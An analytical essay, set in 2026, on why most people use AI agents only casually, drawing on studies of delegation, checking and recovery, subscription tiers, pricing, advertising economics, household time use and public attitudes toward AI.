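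Agents also have to ask before taking some actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, explains that granting permission automatically reduces interruptions but gives people less control and makes it harder for them to see what the agent is doing. The right permissions depend on the person and the situation. The couple might let an agent do anything with a copy of their bank statements, but want to approve every email it sends. With OpenAI's voice feature, people can give Work a task by speaking, but on the web and on phones they have to go back to the screen to approve an action.

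Context is hardest to supply when the person doesn't realize the agent needs it. A participant in the study by Shome and colleagues said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another complained that an agent had planned a trip without asking whether the hotel room should have one bed or two.

Coding agents rarely ask either. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers used coding agents, most often Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. That seems far lower than the 38 percent of sessions in which Perplexity's agent paused to ask something, but a session contains many turns. At about 13 prompts per session, the chance of at least one question would be

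1 − (1 − 0.03)¹³ ≈ 33%

The real share is probably lower, because a few very long sessions raise the average. Still, the two agents may differ much less than the raw figures suggest. One question every 30 turns or so may be enough for a programmer, but it would be more of a problem for the couple, who know things about their spending that aren't in any file.

People also can't easily tell beforehand how much of their allowance a job will use. OpenAI says this depends on the task, the amount of text, the model, the level of reasoning and the speed, and its examples are based on coding. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code finished the median turn in about 20 seconds and nine out of ten within a minute and a half, but one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. Cost also varied with how people worked. The median for 100 lines of finished code was $0.92 when the developer and the agent both wrote some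 of it, and $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything. Programmers soon learn roughly what to expect, but someone giving an agent a budget to work on for the first time has no basis for an estimate.

### Checking the result

Even professional developers spend much of their time with AI agents correcting them. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code or pushed back against its work on 50.2 percent of prompts. They usually let the agent finish, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Across all the agents, only 59.4 percent of the code they wrote remained in the version developers saved, and people deleted most of the rest.

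Agents appear to have failed less than half the time. A language model rated 87.5 percent of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and two human raters gave similar scores to a sample. The most common type of user was what the study calls an "expert nitpicker", someone with a stable goal who corrects details until the result is right. Correcting an agent may simply be how these people work. They can also see what is wrong, which a beginner often can't. The developers had all agreed to share their sessions publicly, so they were probably more experienced with agents than most.

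Experts also miss flaws in AI output. When agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code, it contained 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, so some may be harmless, and people may use agents for different kinds of code than they write themselves. But developers pushed back about as often in both cases, so the extra weaknesses got past people who were paying attention.

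Most office work has no automated scanner, and OpenAI points out that many tasks lack clear criteria for checking the result. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues noticed that an agent had given information about courses that did not exist, and would have preferred it to admit that it didn't know or link to a better source.

Showing people everything the agent does doesn't help much. Some participants wanted progress reports and others wanted only the final result, but people in both groups struggled to find the important steps in long, uniform logs. The agents also used methods that their users couldn't follow. One person who asked for slides was surprised to see the agent write them in HTML, the code behind web pages.

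### Recovering from a failure

People can only recover from a failure if they notice it, and failures by AI agents aren't always easy to notice. Fourteen of the 31 people in the study by Shome and colleagues ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message. Some participants didn't realize anything had gone wrong, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance.

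Smaller fixes were also frustrating. One person felt that the agent took longer to remove a block of text from a slide than to make the other seven slides. Several decided that starting again would be quicker than asking for changes, and some wanted a pause or stop button. Even programmers sometimes give up. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was people interrupting the agent and leaving before it produced anything useful.

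Yet the first-time users liked the agents. Shome and colleagues had them fill in a standard usability questionnaire, and average scores ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. The average product scores about 68. The researchers had chosen simple tasks that the agents could finish, and novelty may have made people generous. Even so, the scores suggest that agents are not so hard to use that ordinary people give up immediately. If difficulty puts people off, it probably does so over repeated use, as failures add up or the tasks become more important.

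### What better models remove

One reply to these findings is that better models will work out what people want, so nobody will need to be good at prompting. This is largely right about the wording of requests. Current models can usually interpret a clumsy sentence, and the couple don't need special phrases to ask for a budget.

Better models also need less correction. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test built from real coding sessions, a simulated user guides each agent through a task, and stronger agents needed far fewer corrections. The test works best for tasks with clear goals, and the Oxford results are a reason not to rely too much on simulated users. But more capable agents probably make fewer mistakes for real users too.

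People may still need to check an agent's work when it makes fewer mistakes, and each mistake then takes longer to find. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a job. If the agent gets every second job wrong, a person spends 20 minutes checking, on average, for each mistake they find. If it gets one in 20 wrong, they spend 200 minutes. At some point it makes sense to stop checking a holiday plan, but a tax return may still be worth checking every time, and it's harder to stay careful when the last 19 jobs were fine.

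No model can infer facts that only the user knows, such as who J. Miller is. Models can request those facts, and future ones may get better at detecting when they need to. Permissions are different because the couple have to decide how much risk to take with their accounts. A more reliable agent would make that decision easier, but they would still have to make it. Shome and colleagues argue that, for this reason, delegation, oversight and recovery will remain problems however capable the models become.

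How hard it is to choose between products depends on how companies design them, and a new model can make the choice harder by adding another name to the menu. The model itself could help people think of uses. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to explain a feature and propose a use for it based on the person's work. That could help people who already use AI at work, but someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month for recipes is unlikely to try it.

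Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on the model's capability, people would use agents similarly wherever the same model was available. Instead, Codex use is rare among people with individual accounts but nearly universal at OpenAI. They attribute the difference to factors such as access to files, management expectations, skills and ways of reviewing the work. This is good evidence that a capable model alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that the tools are too hard to use, because OpenAI's staff also have far more work that suits an agent.

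## Do casual users have the same AI in front of them?

Casual users usually don't have the same AI as heavy users. In late 2026, people with free accounts had smaller models and less access to agents than subscribers did. But the free versions had improved a lot during the year, and most people whose employers paid for an account still didn't use a coding agent.

### What each plan includes

The table compares individual plans at the end of 2026, based mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Google's *Get more out of Gemini* and Anthropic's list of plans.

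| | Free | About $20 a month | Top plans (from about $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** models in chats | Luna | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 on its way | The same, plus GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra |
| Reasoning | A "Think" button, also using Luna | Medium and High | Also Extra High and Pro |
| Limits | Unlimited text, separate limits on files and other tools | Higher | Highest, with a cap on GPT-6 Pro |
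| Agents | Limited Codex, Work on a computer | Codex and Work, including Astra | The same with larger allowances, and "dots" |
| **Claude** models | Sonnet, Haiku | Also Opus, with Fable at extra cost | Also Fable, for up to half the weekly allowance |
| Limits | Low | Standard | 5 or 10 times the $20 plan's weekly limit |
| Agents | No Claude Code or scheduled tasks | Claude Code, Cowork | The same |
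| **Gemini** models | Chosen automatically | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Limits | Standard | 4 times the free limit | 20 or 80 times the free limit |
| Agents | Deep Research, which writes reports | Also a browser agent, in some countries | The same with larger allowances |

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which Luna model free users have. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), free accounts began to get GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, and Moon (2026) reported the same expansion in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*. But the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in December, though both are small, cheap models.

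A $20 subscription buys different things from different companies. Anthropic's includes Claude Code but not Fable, its best widely available model, which these subscribers pay for by the amount they use (*Claude Fable models on your plan*). OpenAI includes Astra in the $20 plan, but only in Work and Codex. Google's $20 subscribers don't get Carbon in the Gemini app, though in some countries they can use it through Google Search. A subscriber could easily have access to a company's top model and never open the product that contains it.

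ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers who use the "Instant" setting also have to change it themselves to get deeper reasoning. ChatGPT doesn't switch automatically when a question is hard, and OpenAI notes that typing "think harder" doesn't change the reasoning level.

The limits on free accounts matter most for long tasks. Free ChatGPT accounts have separate limits for file uploads and data analysis, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Since May 2026, Google has measured Gemini use by the computing it takes, so a complex request uses more of the allowance than a simple one. Someone who asks for recipes may never reach a limit, while someone trying a big job for the first time could reach it quickly. In June, OpenAI let free users enter only about 12 pages of text at once, so the couple could not have pasted in all 24 of their bank statements.

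Access to agents also depends on the user's device. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reports that only subscribers could use ChatGPT Work on the web at launch. A free user with only a phone therefore could not use it. A dot, by contrast, is an agent with its own computer in the cloud. It keeps working between conversations and, in the United States, can text its owner. The $500 ChatGPT plan mainly adds speed and a larger allowance. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that the plan's fastest mode uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate.

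### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, posted a widely read explanation of why people disagree so much about AI. He thought many people had tried free ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let that experience shape their opinion too much. They laughed at its invented facts, or at videos of its voice mode failing to work out whether to drive or walk to a car wash. In his view, people could learn little from those free, outdated models about the newest agents, especially Codex and Claude Code.

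Karpathy argued that paying $200 a month would not fully close the gap, because the newest models had improved most in technical fields and less noticeably in search, writing and advice. One reason is that companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can score a program by running tests on it, but essays are much harder to score. Another reason is that businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies concentrate on it.

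The second group paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched an agent finish work that once took days or weeks, and were the most likely to be astonished by AI. Karpathy concluded that both groups were describing something real and talking past each other. A company's voice mode could fail a silly question while another of its products could spend an hour competently reorganizing a large program.

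The argument combines three claims, about when people last tried AI, which version they used and what they used it for. Each claim needs separate evidence.

The claim about timing is the weakest. The YouGov and Ipsos polls from early 2026 defined AI differently, but together they suggest that only about one adult in eight had tried it but did not use it weekly. Most people who had tried AI had used it recently. Some of them may still have held opinions from a year earlier, and people who had never tried it could have formed theirs from the videos.

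There is better evidence that people were using weaker versions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked, gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Someone using voice mode could therefore get a model from the GPT-4o era, about two years old. Willison thought this was surprising because people expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. A model's name can also mislead. In August, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation in ordinary chats but kept a different version under the same name in Work and Codex.

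Karpathy's example is now out of date. OpenAI introduced a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July. By November almost everyone who spoke to ChatGPT was using it, and voice use had nearly doubled, according to the Ukrainian edition of OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026). We would expect that increase if a weak model had been putting people off. But GPT-Live also sounds more natural, and OpenAI added features such as plugins in September, so the model's intelligence may not be the main cause.

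The free text model also improved, but it was still weaker than the one subscribers had. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna makes 62 percent fewer factual errors than the previous default. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticizes the same change for giving free users more chats but a weaker model than subscribers had.

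The claim about purpose fits how people use ChatGPT. Few messages on its individual plans ask for technical help, so most use is in areas where Karpathy saw less dramatic progress. A 62 percent drop in factual errors is still a large improvement for someone who asks about health or tax, but it is hard to notice. Someone reading an answer about tax can't see the mistake that an older model would have made, whereas a programmer can see that a program now works. This may be why better models have changed casual users' opinions less than programmers'.

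Karpathy is also an extreme case. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents. The article also describes a third group, people who understand AI and want nothing to do with it. A better free model would not change their minds.

### Does price keep casual users casual?

Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to heavier use. Employer accounts offer a rough test, because they give people a stronger version without their having to pay. People with these accounts were far more likely to use Codex in June than people with individual ones, but more than four-fifths still didn't use it. Some of them probably couldn't, because their administrator had not turned it on. Not having to pay may have contributed to the difference between the two groups, but so did having suitable work. The sevenfold gap in reasoning among Plus subscribers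 can't be due to price either, because they all pay the same.

Light use is also a reason not to pay. Members of the Rutgers panel averaged about one ChatGPT conversation a week. At that rate, a $20 monthly subscription would cost nearly $5 per conversation, and the $8 Go plan would cost almost $2. These people might find a stronger model useful, but it is reasonable for them not to pay that much for it. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) similarly concludes that many people may not need to pay.

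Users often don't pay for their own subscriptions. In the March poll, an employer or school provided about three in seven ChatGPT subscriptions. It will take time to see how this is changing. Ipsos (2026) asked workers in July which AI services they paid for, but in October Epoch AI stopped asking who paid for each service used at work and asked about all of them together instead.

Several paid features became free during 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* advertised ten times as many messages as a free account allowed, but that advantage ended for text chats in August. In October, OpenAI opened its Finances feature to free users in the United States, who could then connect their bank accounts and ask about their spending without downloading statements or setting up an agent.

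None of these changes isolates the effect of price. The unlimited chats arrived within about a week of a new default model and the Think button, so any rise in use could be due to all three. Codex use grew after OpenAI opened it to free accounts, but the product was changing in other ways at the same time.

The Decoder notes that people largely ignored ChatGPT's menu for switching models. If subscribers don't choose among models they have paid for, giving free users the same menu would probably change little. Making the better model the default should have a larger effect, because users would get it without having to know it exists.

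Price does seem to hold back people who already use AI heavily. In July, Anthropic stopped including Fable 5 in its $20 plan. Subscribers received a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by use (The Decoder, *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*). Even on the more expensive plans, Anthropic capped Fable at half of the customer's limits, and it acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) explains that Anthropic, worried about computing capacity, had planned to remove Fable from subscriptions altogether, but competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made that untenable. Most people who wanted more Fable than they could afford were not casual users.

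### Models that money couldn't buy

Some people lacked the strongest models in 2026 for reasons other than price. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. The public got the models in July. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organizations also got Astra first in September, with paying customers due to follow within days.

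Anthropic's Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June because of US export controls, Axios reports. A more powerful model, Mythos, remained available only to a few trusted organizations.

These restrictions explain very little about casual use. A delay of two or three weeks hardly matters to someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month on a free plan that wouldn't have included the model anyway. Nearly everyone, including most heavy users, couldn't use Mythos, so restricting it can't explain the difference between the groups.

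Where people live has a more lasting effect. At launch, OpenAI did not offer dots to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so a German and an American could pay for the same plan and get different agents. Google's browser agent works only in the United States and India. These restrictions might hold back some keen users in Europe, but they can't explain light use in the United States, where most of the new features were available.

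### What advertising could pay for

OpenAI shows ads to free users in some countries, and its Go plan may include them too. This changes the economics of free accounts. Without ads, every message from a free user costs the company money. With ads, a message can also bring in income, and the company can afford a stronger model whenever

ad income per conversation ≥ cost per conversation

OpenAI's developer prices give a rough idea of the cost. For a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1 for text it reads and $6 for text it writes, while Sol costs $5 and $30. Suppose a model reads 10,000 tokens in one conversation and writes five replies of 400 tokens each. The second row adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply.

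| One conversation | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick replies | 2 cents | 11 cents |
| With reasoning | 17 cents | 86 cents |

OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than the prices it charges. Even at these prices, serving someone who has one conversation a week with Sol without reasoning would cost less than 50 cents a month. Ads could plausibly cover that in a rich country, where companies usually pay more to reach people. Ads would be less likely to cover it in poorer countries, where much of ChatGPT's recent growth has been. With reasoning, serving the same person would cost nearly $4 a month, which helps explain why the free Think button uses Luna.

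Ads are a much worse fit for agents. If an agent running on Sol wrote 100,000 tokens during a job and reread two million at the 90 percent discount for stored text, the job would cost about $4. The person might write one request, leave for half an hour and come back to a finished spreadsheet, which leaves very little time to show them ads. Advertising could therefore give casual users a much better chatbot while people or their employers still paid for most use of agents.

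## Do most people have a reason to use AI more?

Most people have few long tasks at home that an AI agent could do, so they have less reason to use AI heavily than its makers suggest. Many people also distrust AI, but distrust doesn't reliably predict who uses it. Adults under 30 are the most likely both to use chatbots and to expect AI to harm society.

### A capability gap or a lack of need?

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that a huge number of ChatGPT users do very little with it. OpenAI's figures showed that 80 percent of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day on average. Evans reasoned that if people open ChatGPT a couple of times a week and can't think of a use for it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives, even though AI is supposed to transform how people use computers. He suspected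 that OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks "product-market fit", meaning that it doesn't clearly meet a need that many people have.

Evans also doubted that a better model would solve the problem, though he said it might. Someone who can't think of a use this week may not think of one with a stronger model either, and a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need. He compared chatbots to web browsers, which are also little more than a place to type and a place to read. Companies found few ways to improve browsers, and most of the value went to the websites and services people reached through them. The products that make AI part of daily life may likewise come from someone other than OpenAI.

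The message count is weaker evidence than Evans suggests. A thousand messages a year is 19 a week, so someone who sent fewer could still use ChatGPT most days. The Rutgers panel's average of one conversation a week supports him better. AI use has also become more frequent since he wrote, but by the rough estimate from Epoch AI's polls, only about three in ten weekly users used it daily or nearly every day in August.

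People can also need something they rarely use, such as tax software, which many people open once a year and would be worse off without. In Pew Research Center's February poll, 30 percent of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it. Since 49 percent use chatbots, about six in ten users feel more productive with them. ChatGPT therefore seems to meet a real need, though a modest one for most people. Evans's claim that it hasn't transformed how most people use computers is better supported.

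### OpenAI's answer

A month earlier, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had given the opposite explanation. It calls AI "a very counterintuitive technology" and argues that people discover what it is good for by exploring it together. The uses people found for ChatGPT after its release surprised OpenAI. The essay gives a family's budget as one example of what AI can help with.

In its January report on the capability overhang, OpenAI says the gap will not close by itself. It attributes the gap partly to a lack of access and partly to a lack of "agency", which it defines as the ability and incentive to use AI meaningfully in real work. But ability and incentive are very different. Someone can learn to analyze spreadsheets with AI in a training course and still have none they need to analyze. By combining the two, OpenAI avoids the question Evans raised.

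OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also described most use as relatively shallow and expected experience to help close the gap, according to Fortune (2026). Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the company treats people who use more reasoning as more productive. OpenAI's main evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose work suits AI would probably both use those features more and save more time, so the survey doesn't show that everyone else would gain as much.

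Simo, OpenAI's head of product, partly agreed with Evans. Simo wrote that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that ChatGPT should become an assistant that remembers people's goals and offers help without being asked. Both expected a new kind of product to deepen use, but Simo expected OpenAI to build it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Change | If most people lack a need | If most people haven't discovered the uses |
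|---|---|---|
| A better model in the same chatbot | Casual users carry on as before | Some casual users notice and do more |
| Someone shows them a new use | They try it and return to old habits | They keep using it and find others |
| Two people have similar tasks | They use AI about equally | The one who has explored more uses AI much more |
| A new product does one job well | People who have that job use it | They go on to use AI for other jobs too |

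### How many household tasks suit an agent?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives an idea of how much suitable work people have at home. In 2025, interviewers asked about 6,100 people aged 15 and over what they had done the day before.

| Activity | Average minutes a day | Share who did it on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 182 | 40% |
| Cooking and cleaning up afterward | 43 | 65% |
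| Housework | 34 | 36% |
| Buying goods | 18 | 35% |
| Homework and research | 12 | 7% |
| Phone calls, mail and e-mail | 11 | 19% |
| Lawn and garden care | 11 | 10% |
| Household management | 10 | 19% |

Household management, which includes paperwork and planning parties, is the closest match to what an agent can do. It takes the average person about 71 minutes a week, and some of it requires a person. Shopping and messages add to that time, but people do much of their shopping in stores, and most presumably don't want an agent to call their friends. Cooking, housework and gardening take far longer, and no agent on a computer can do them. People spend about 18 times as long on paid work as on household management, even though the average includes people without jobs.

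Agents are most useful for digital tasks that are long enough to be worth describing, come up repeatedly and are easy to check. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Task | Long? | Digital? | How often? | Easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget from bank statements | Yes | Yes | Monthly or yearly | Partly |
| Tax return | Yes | Mostly | Yearly | No |
| Planning a holiday | Yes | Yes | Once or twice a year | Mostly |
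| Comparing insurance | Yes | Yes | Yearly | Partly |
| Ordering groceries | No | Yes | Weekly | Yes |
| Cooking dinner | Yes | No | Daily | Yes |

None of these tasks does well on all four. The long digital ones come up rarely or are hard to check, and the frequent ones are short or physical. This fits how people have used agents so far. Many of the personal requests to Perplexity's browser agent were small, and few people used Codex mainly for their own finances.

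Time diaries miss some of the need, though. They record only a person's main activity, so they leave out a bill someone pays while watching television. Averages also hide the weeks when someone is moving house or settling a relative's estate. OpenAI's report describes Mark Jeffrey, a Belgian cancer patient who used ChatGPT to interpret lab results, translate medical reports and understand reimbursement rules. OpenAI chose the story to promote its product, but it is a good example of how a very large need can arise suddenly. Diaries also can't show tasks that people never start, such as a budget that a couple would like to have but have never made.

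Browsing records suggest that AI could help with many more small tasks. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, had a language model judge which activities on each website ChatGPT could do or assist with. Those activities made up 39 percent of US households' browsing time on home computers in 2021. But the most suitable websites were for things like reference and study, where someone might ask a chatbot a question. Few of these activities would be worth delegating to an agent.

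Blank and colleagues then found that households with more suitable browsing were only slightly more likely to try ChatGPT. A household one standard deviation above the average was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it by December 2024, when about 16 percent of all households had. This gives each side some support. Need does affect who adopts AI, but many households that seemed to have a use for ChatGPT had not tried it, at least on a home computer.

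The same study estimates that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive online tasks for households that adopted it. If that is right, even light use was already valuable. However, the estimate depends on a finding that adopters' leisure browsing rose by about 150 log points, or more than quadrupled, which seems implausibly large for the effect of a chatbot.

### Why non-users say they don't use chatbots

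People who don't use AI may have no need for it, or they may have a use for it but refuse. Those with no need could quickly become users if they changed jobs or became ill, but those who refuse because of privacy would first have to trust a promise about their data.

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how the 51 percent of US adults who never used chatbots in February rated five possible reasons for not using them.

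| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

"Not interested" was the most common reason, but it could mean either a lack of need or a dislike of AI, and the pollsters did not offer lack of need as a separate answer. The next two reasons are closer to a refusal to use AI. The percentages for the major reasons add up to 191, so the average non-user named about two, and at least 14 percent named both a lack of interest and privacy. Many non-users probably can't separate their lack of interest from their privacy concerns, because they have little reason to weigh the privacy risks of something they don't want.

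Twenty-nine percent of non-users, or about 15 percent of all adults, said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason they don't use one. Lack of interest and distrust were much more common reasons. Many non-users have presumably never tried a chatbot, so their answers about difficulty reflect how hard they expect chatbots to be.

Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start using AI within a year, and 40 percent thought it was not at all likely. Only 21 percent thought it at least somewhat likely, which is about 11 percent of all adults. But SSRS found that weekly use rose by 13 percentage points between February and May alone. Some of the new weekly users had used AI before, but less often, and SSRS may have overestimated the increase. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that people who aren't interested now will stay that way.

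The poll asked only non-users why they don't use AI. Light users probably have different reasons for not using it more, since someone who already asks ChatGPT for recipes has some interest in it and knows how to use it.

### Embracing, limiting and avoiding AI

Gabriel Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, compares using AI to eating meat, which some people embrace, some limit and some avoid. He estimates that about a third of Americans use AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never. Weinberg founded DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, so he has a commercial interest in people being wary of other companies' AI.

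The three groups are useful, but their sizes depend heavily on the thresholds. Weinberg cites a Searchlight Institute survey in which 30 percent of people used AI at least a few times a month and 29 percent had used it but did so once a month or less. He also cites Microsoft data showing that just over 30 percent of working-age Americans used AI for at least 90 minutes a month. That threshold is only three minutes a day, so Weinberg's active users include many people whom other studies would call casual. His estimate also looks low beside the two May polls that found 65 percent of adults using AI every week.

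A larger problem is that "limiting" AI implies a decision. Weinberg concludes that many people deliberately hold back, citing the concerns they most often gave Searchlight: job losses (42 percent), privacy (35 percent) and misinformation (33 percent). But people can have all these concerns and still use AI whenever they have a question. Someone who used it twice last month may have chosen to use it less, or may have had only two questions. The middle third probably includes both kinds of people, and these surveys can't show how many of each.

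### Do worried people use AI less?

In Pew Research Center's February poll, 40 percent of American adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected it to help. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Seventy-one percent thought it would make their personal information less secure, and only 3 percent thought it would make that information more secure.

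Many people use chatbots despite these worries. If 71 percent of adults expect their information to become less secure and 49 percent use chatbots, at least 20 percent must do both, which is at least two-fifths of all users.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, break down the same poll by age.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect harm to society | Expect benefit to society |
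|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 15% |

Attitudes alone don't decide who uses AI. If they did, adults under 30 would use it least. Age groups also differ in many other ways. Two-thirds of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of those aged 65 and over. Young people also have more work that suits AI. In the time-use survey, people aged 15 to 19 spent almost three and a half hours a day on education, compared with about two minutes for those aged 65 to 74.

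Attitudes are much more closely related to use among people of similar age. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29.

| AI makes them feel | Daily users | People who never use it |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Anger may keep people from using AI, or using it may make them less angry. But anger doesn't seem to have made many Gen Z users stop. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that between 2025 and 2026, the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent, and the share who felt excited fell from 36 to 22 percent. Yet about half still used AI at least weekly, and the share who never used it went from 21 to 19 percent. Their use might have grown without the anger, as it did among adults generally.

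One reason may be that people are often angry about AI's effects on society, which they wouldn't change by using it less. A Gallup researcher told Axios that the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers. Giving up ChatGPT wouldn't bring entry-level jobs back, and it might put a 22-year-old at a disadvantage when applying for the ones that remain. Of the school students Gallup surveyed, 52 percent thought they would need to know how to use AI in college or other later classes.

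Distrust probably affects how deeply people use AI more than how many people use it. People reveal very little about themselves when they ask for a recipe, but they have to share their bank statements if they want an agent to make a budget. Someone who worries about privacy can therefore use a chatbot every day and still refuse to connect it to their inbox.

### Can people want what they have never seen?

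OpenAI could reply that what people want now is a poor guide to what they would find useful. Few people in 2021 would have asked for a chatbot, but hundreds of millions used one within three years. Most casual users have never watched an agent work through a folder of their own documents, so when they say they have no use for one, they may be judging something they can't picture.

This is a reasonable point, but anyone could use the same argument to defend an unpopular product. To test it, researchers could help people try an agent on their own tasks and check several months later whether they still used it without reminders. If most had stopped, it would be hard to argue that they had only lacked a demonstration.

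Experience can also make people less enthusiastic. Gallup found that the share of daily users who felt excited about AI fell 18 points in a year, although the models had improved a lot. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognize its benefits.

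Simo's proactive assistant would help people who can't think of a use for AI, because it could suggest one. It would first have to connect to "all the important people and services" in their lives. Simo promised to do this while protecting privacy, but 71 percent of adults expect AI to make their information less secure, so many may refuse to give the assistant the access it needs.

### When using AI less is a good choice

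Handing a task to AI makes sense only if

time saved > time to describe it + time to check it + expected cost of mistakes + value of doing it yourself + cost to privacy

Suppose a weekly grocery order takes 15 minutes. Describing it to an agent takes three minutes and checking the basket takes five. If one order in ten contains a mistake that takes half an hour to fix, mistakes add an average of three minutes per order. The agent then saves four minutes a week. A person who decides that this isn't worth giving the agent access to their shopping account is making a sensible decision, but they are still part of the capability overhang as OpenAI defines it.

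Some tasks are worth doing without AI because people learn from them or enjoy them. A student who has AI write an essay misses the practice, and many people enjoy planning a holiday. In Gallup's survey, 80 percent of young people thought it at least somewhat likely that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning harder. The question was leading, but the concern is reasonable. A student who uses AI only for feedback on an essay may use far fewer tokens than a classmate and learn more.

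Some people who hold back from using AI are poorly informed about its risks. Li and colleagues showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed. Most participants knew about errors they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of problems with how developers collect and use data. People who worry about privacy may therefore have good reason to, but misjudge what to avoid. For example, someone might refuse to use a chatbot at all when leaving out their name and account numbers would remove most of the risk.

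Some non-users may also be avoiding chatbots because of outdated concerns about accuracy, based on mistakes they heard about years ago. But current models still make errors, and someone who can't check an answer about a medicine has a good reason to ask a pharmacist instead.

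## What happens when the tools are made easier to use?

People have usually used AI more after companies made it simpler, though at least one simpler product failed. However, the companies also tended to release a better model, cut a price or run a promotion at the same time. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's agents had about 3 percent as many weekly users as ChatGPT, up from about 0.6 percent in the middle of the year. Easier design probably caused some of that growth.

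A clean test of usability would give the simpler product to a random half of users and leave the rest with the old one, but product launches don't work that way. The next best evidence is how quickly use changed, what else changed at the same time, and whether use grew most among the people who had found the old version hardest to use.

### When ChatGPT chose the model

Until August 2025, anyone who wanted ChatGPT to reason had to pick a reasoning model such as o3 from a menu. GPT-5 automatically selected how to handle each question, so people no longer had to switch by hand between fast replies, reasoning and coding (9to5Mac, 2025).

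Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the share of users who used a reasoning model each day (quoted in Willison, 2025).

| Plan | Before GPT-5 | Just after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

The share rose at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among Plus subscribers. People don't acquire new skills or needs in a few days, so the menu had almost certainly been an obstacle. Willison took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

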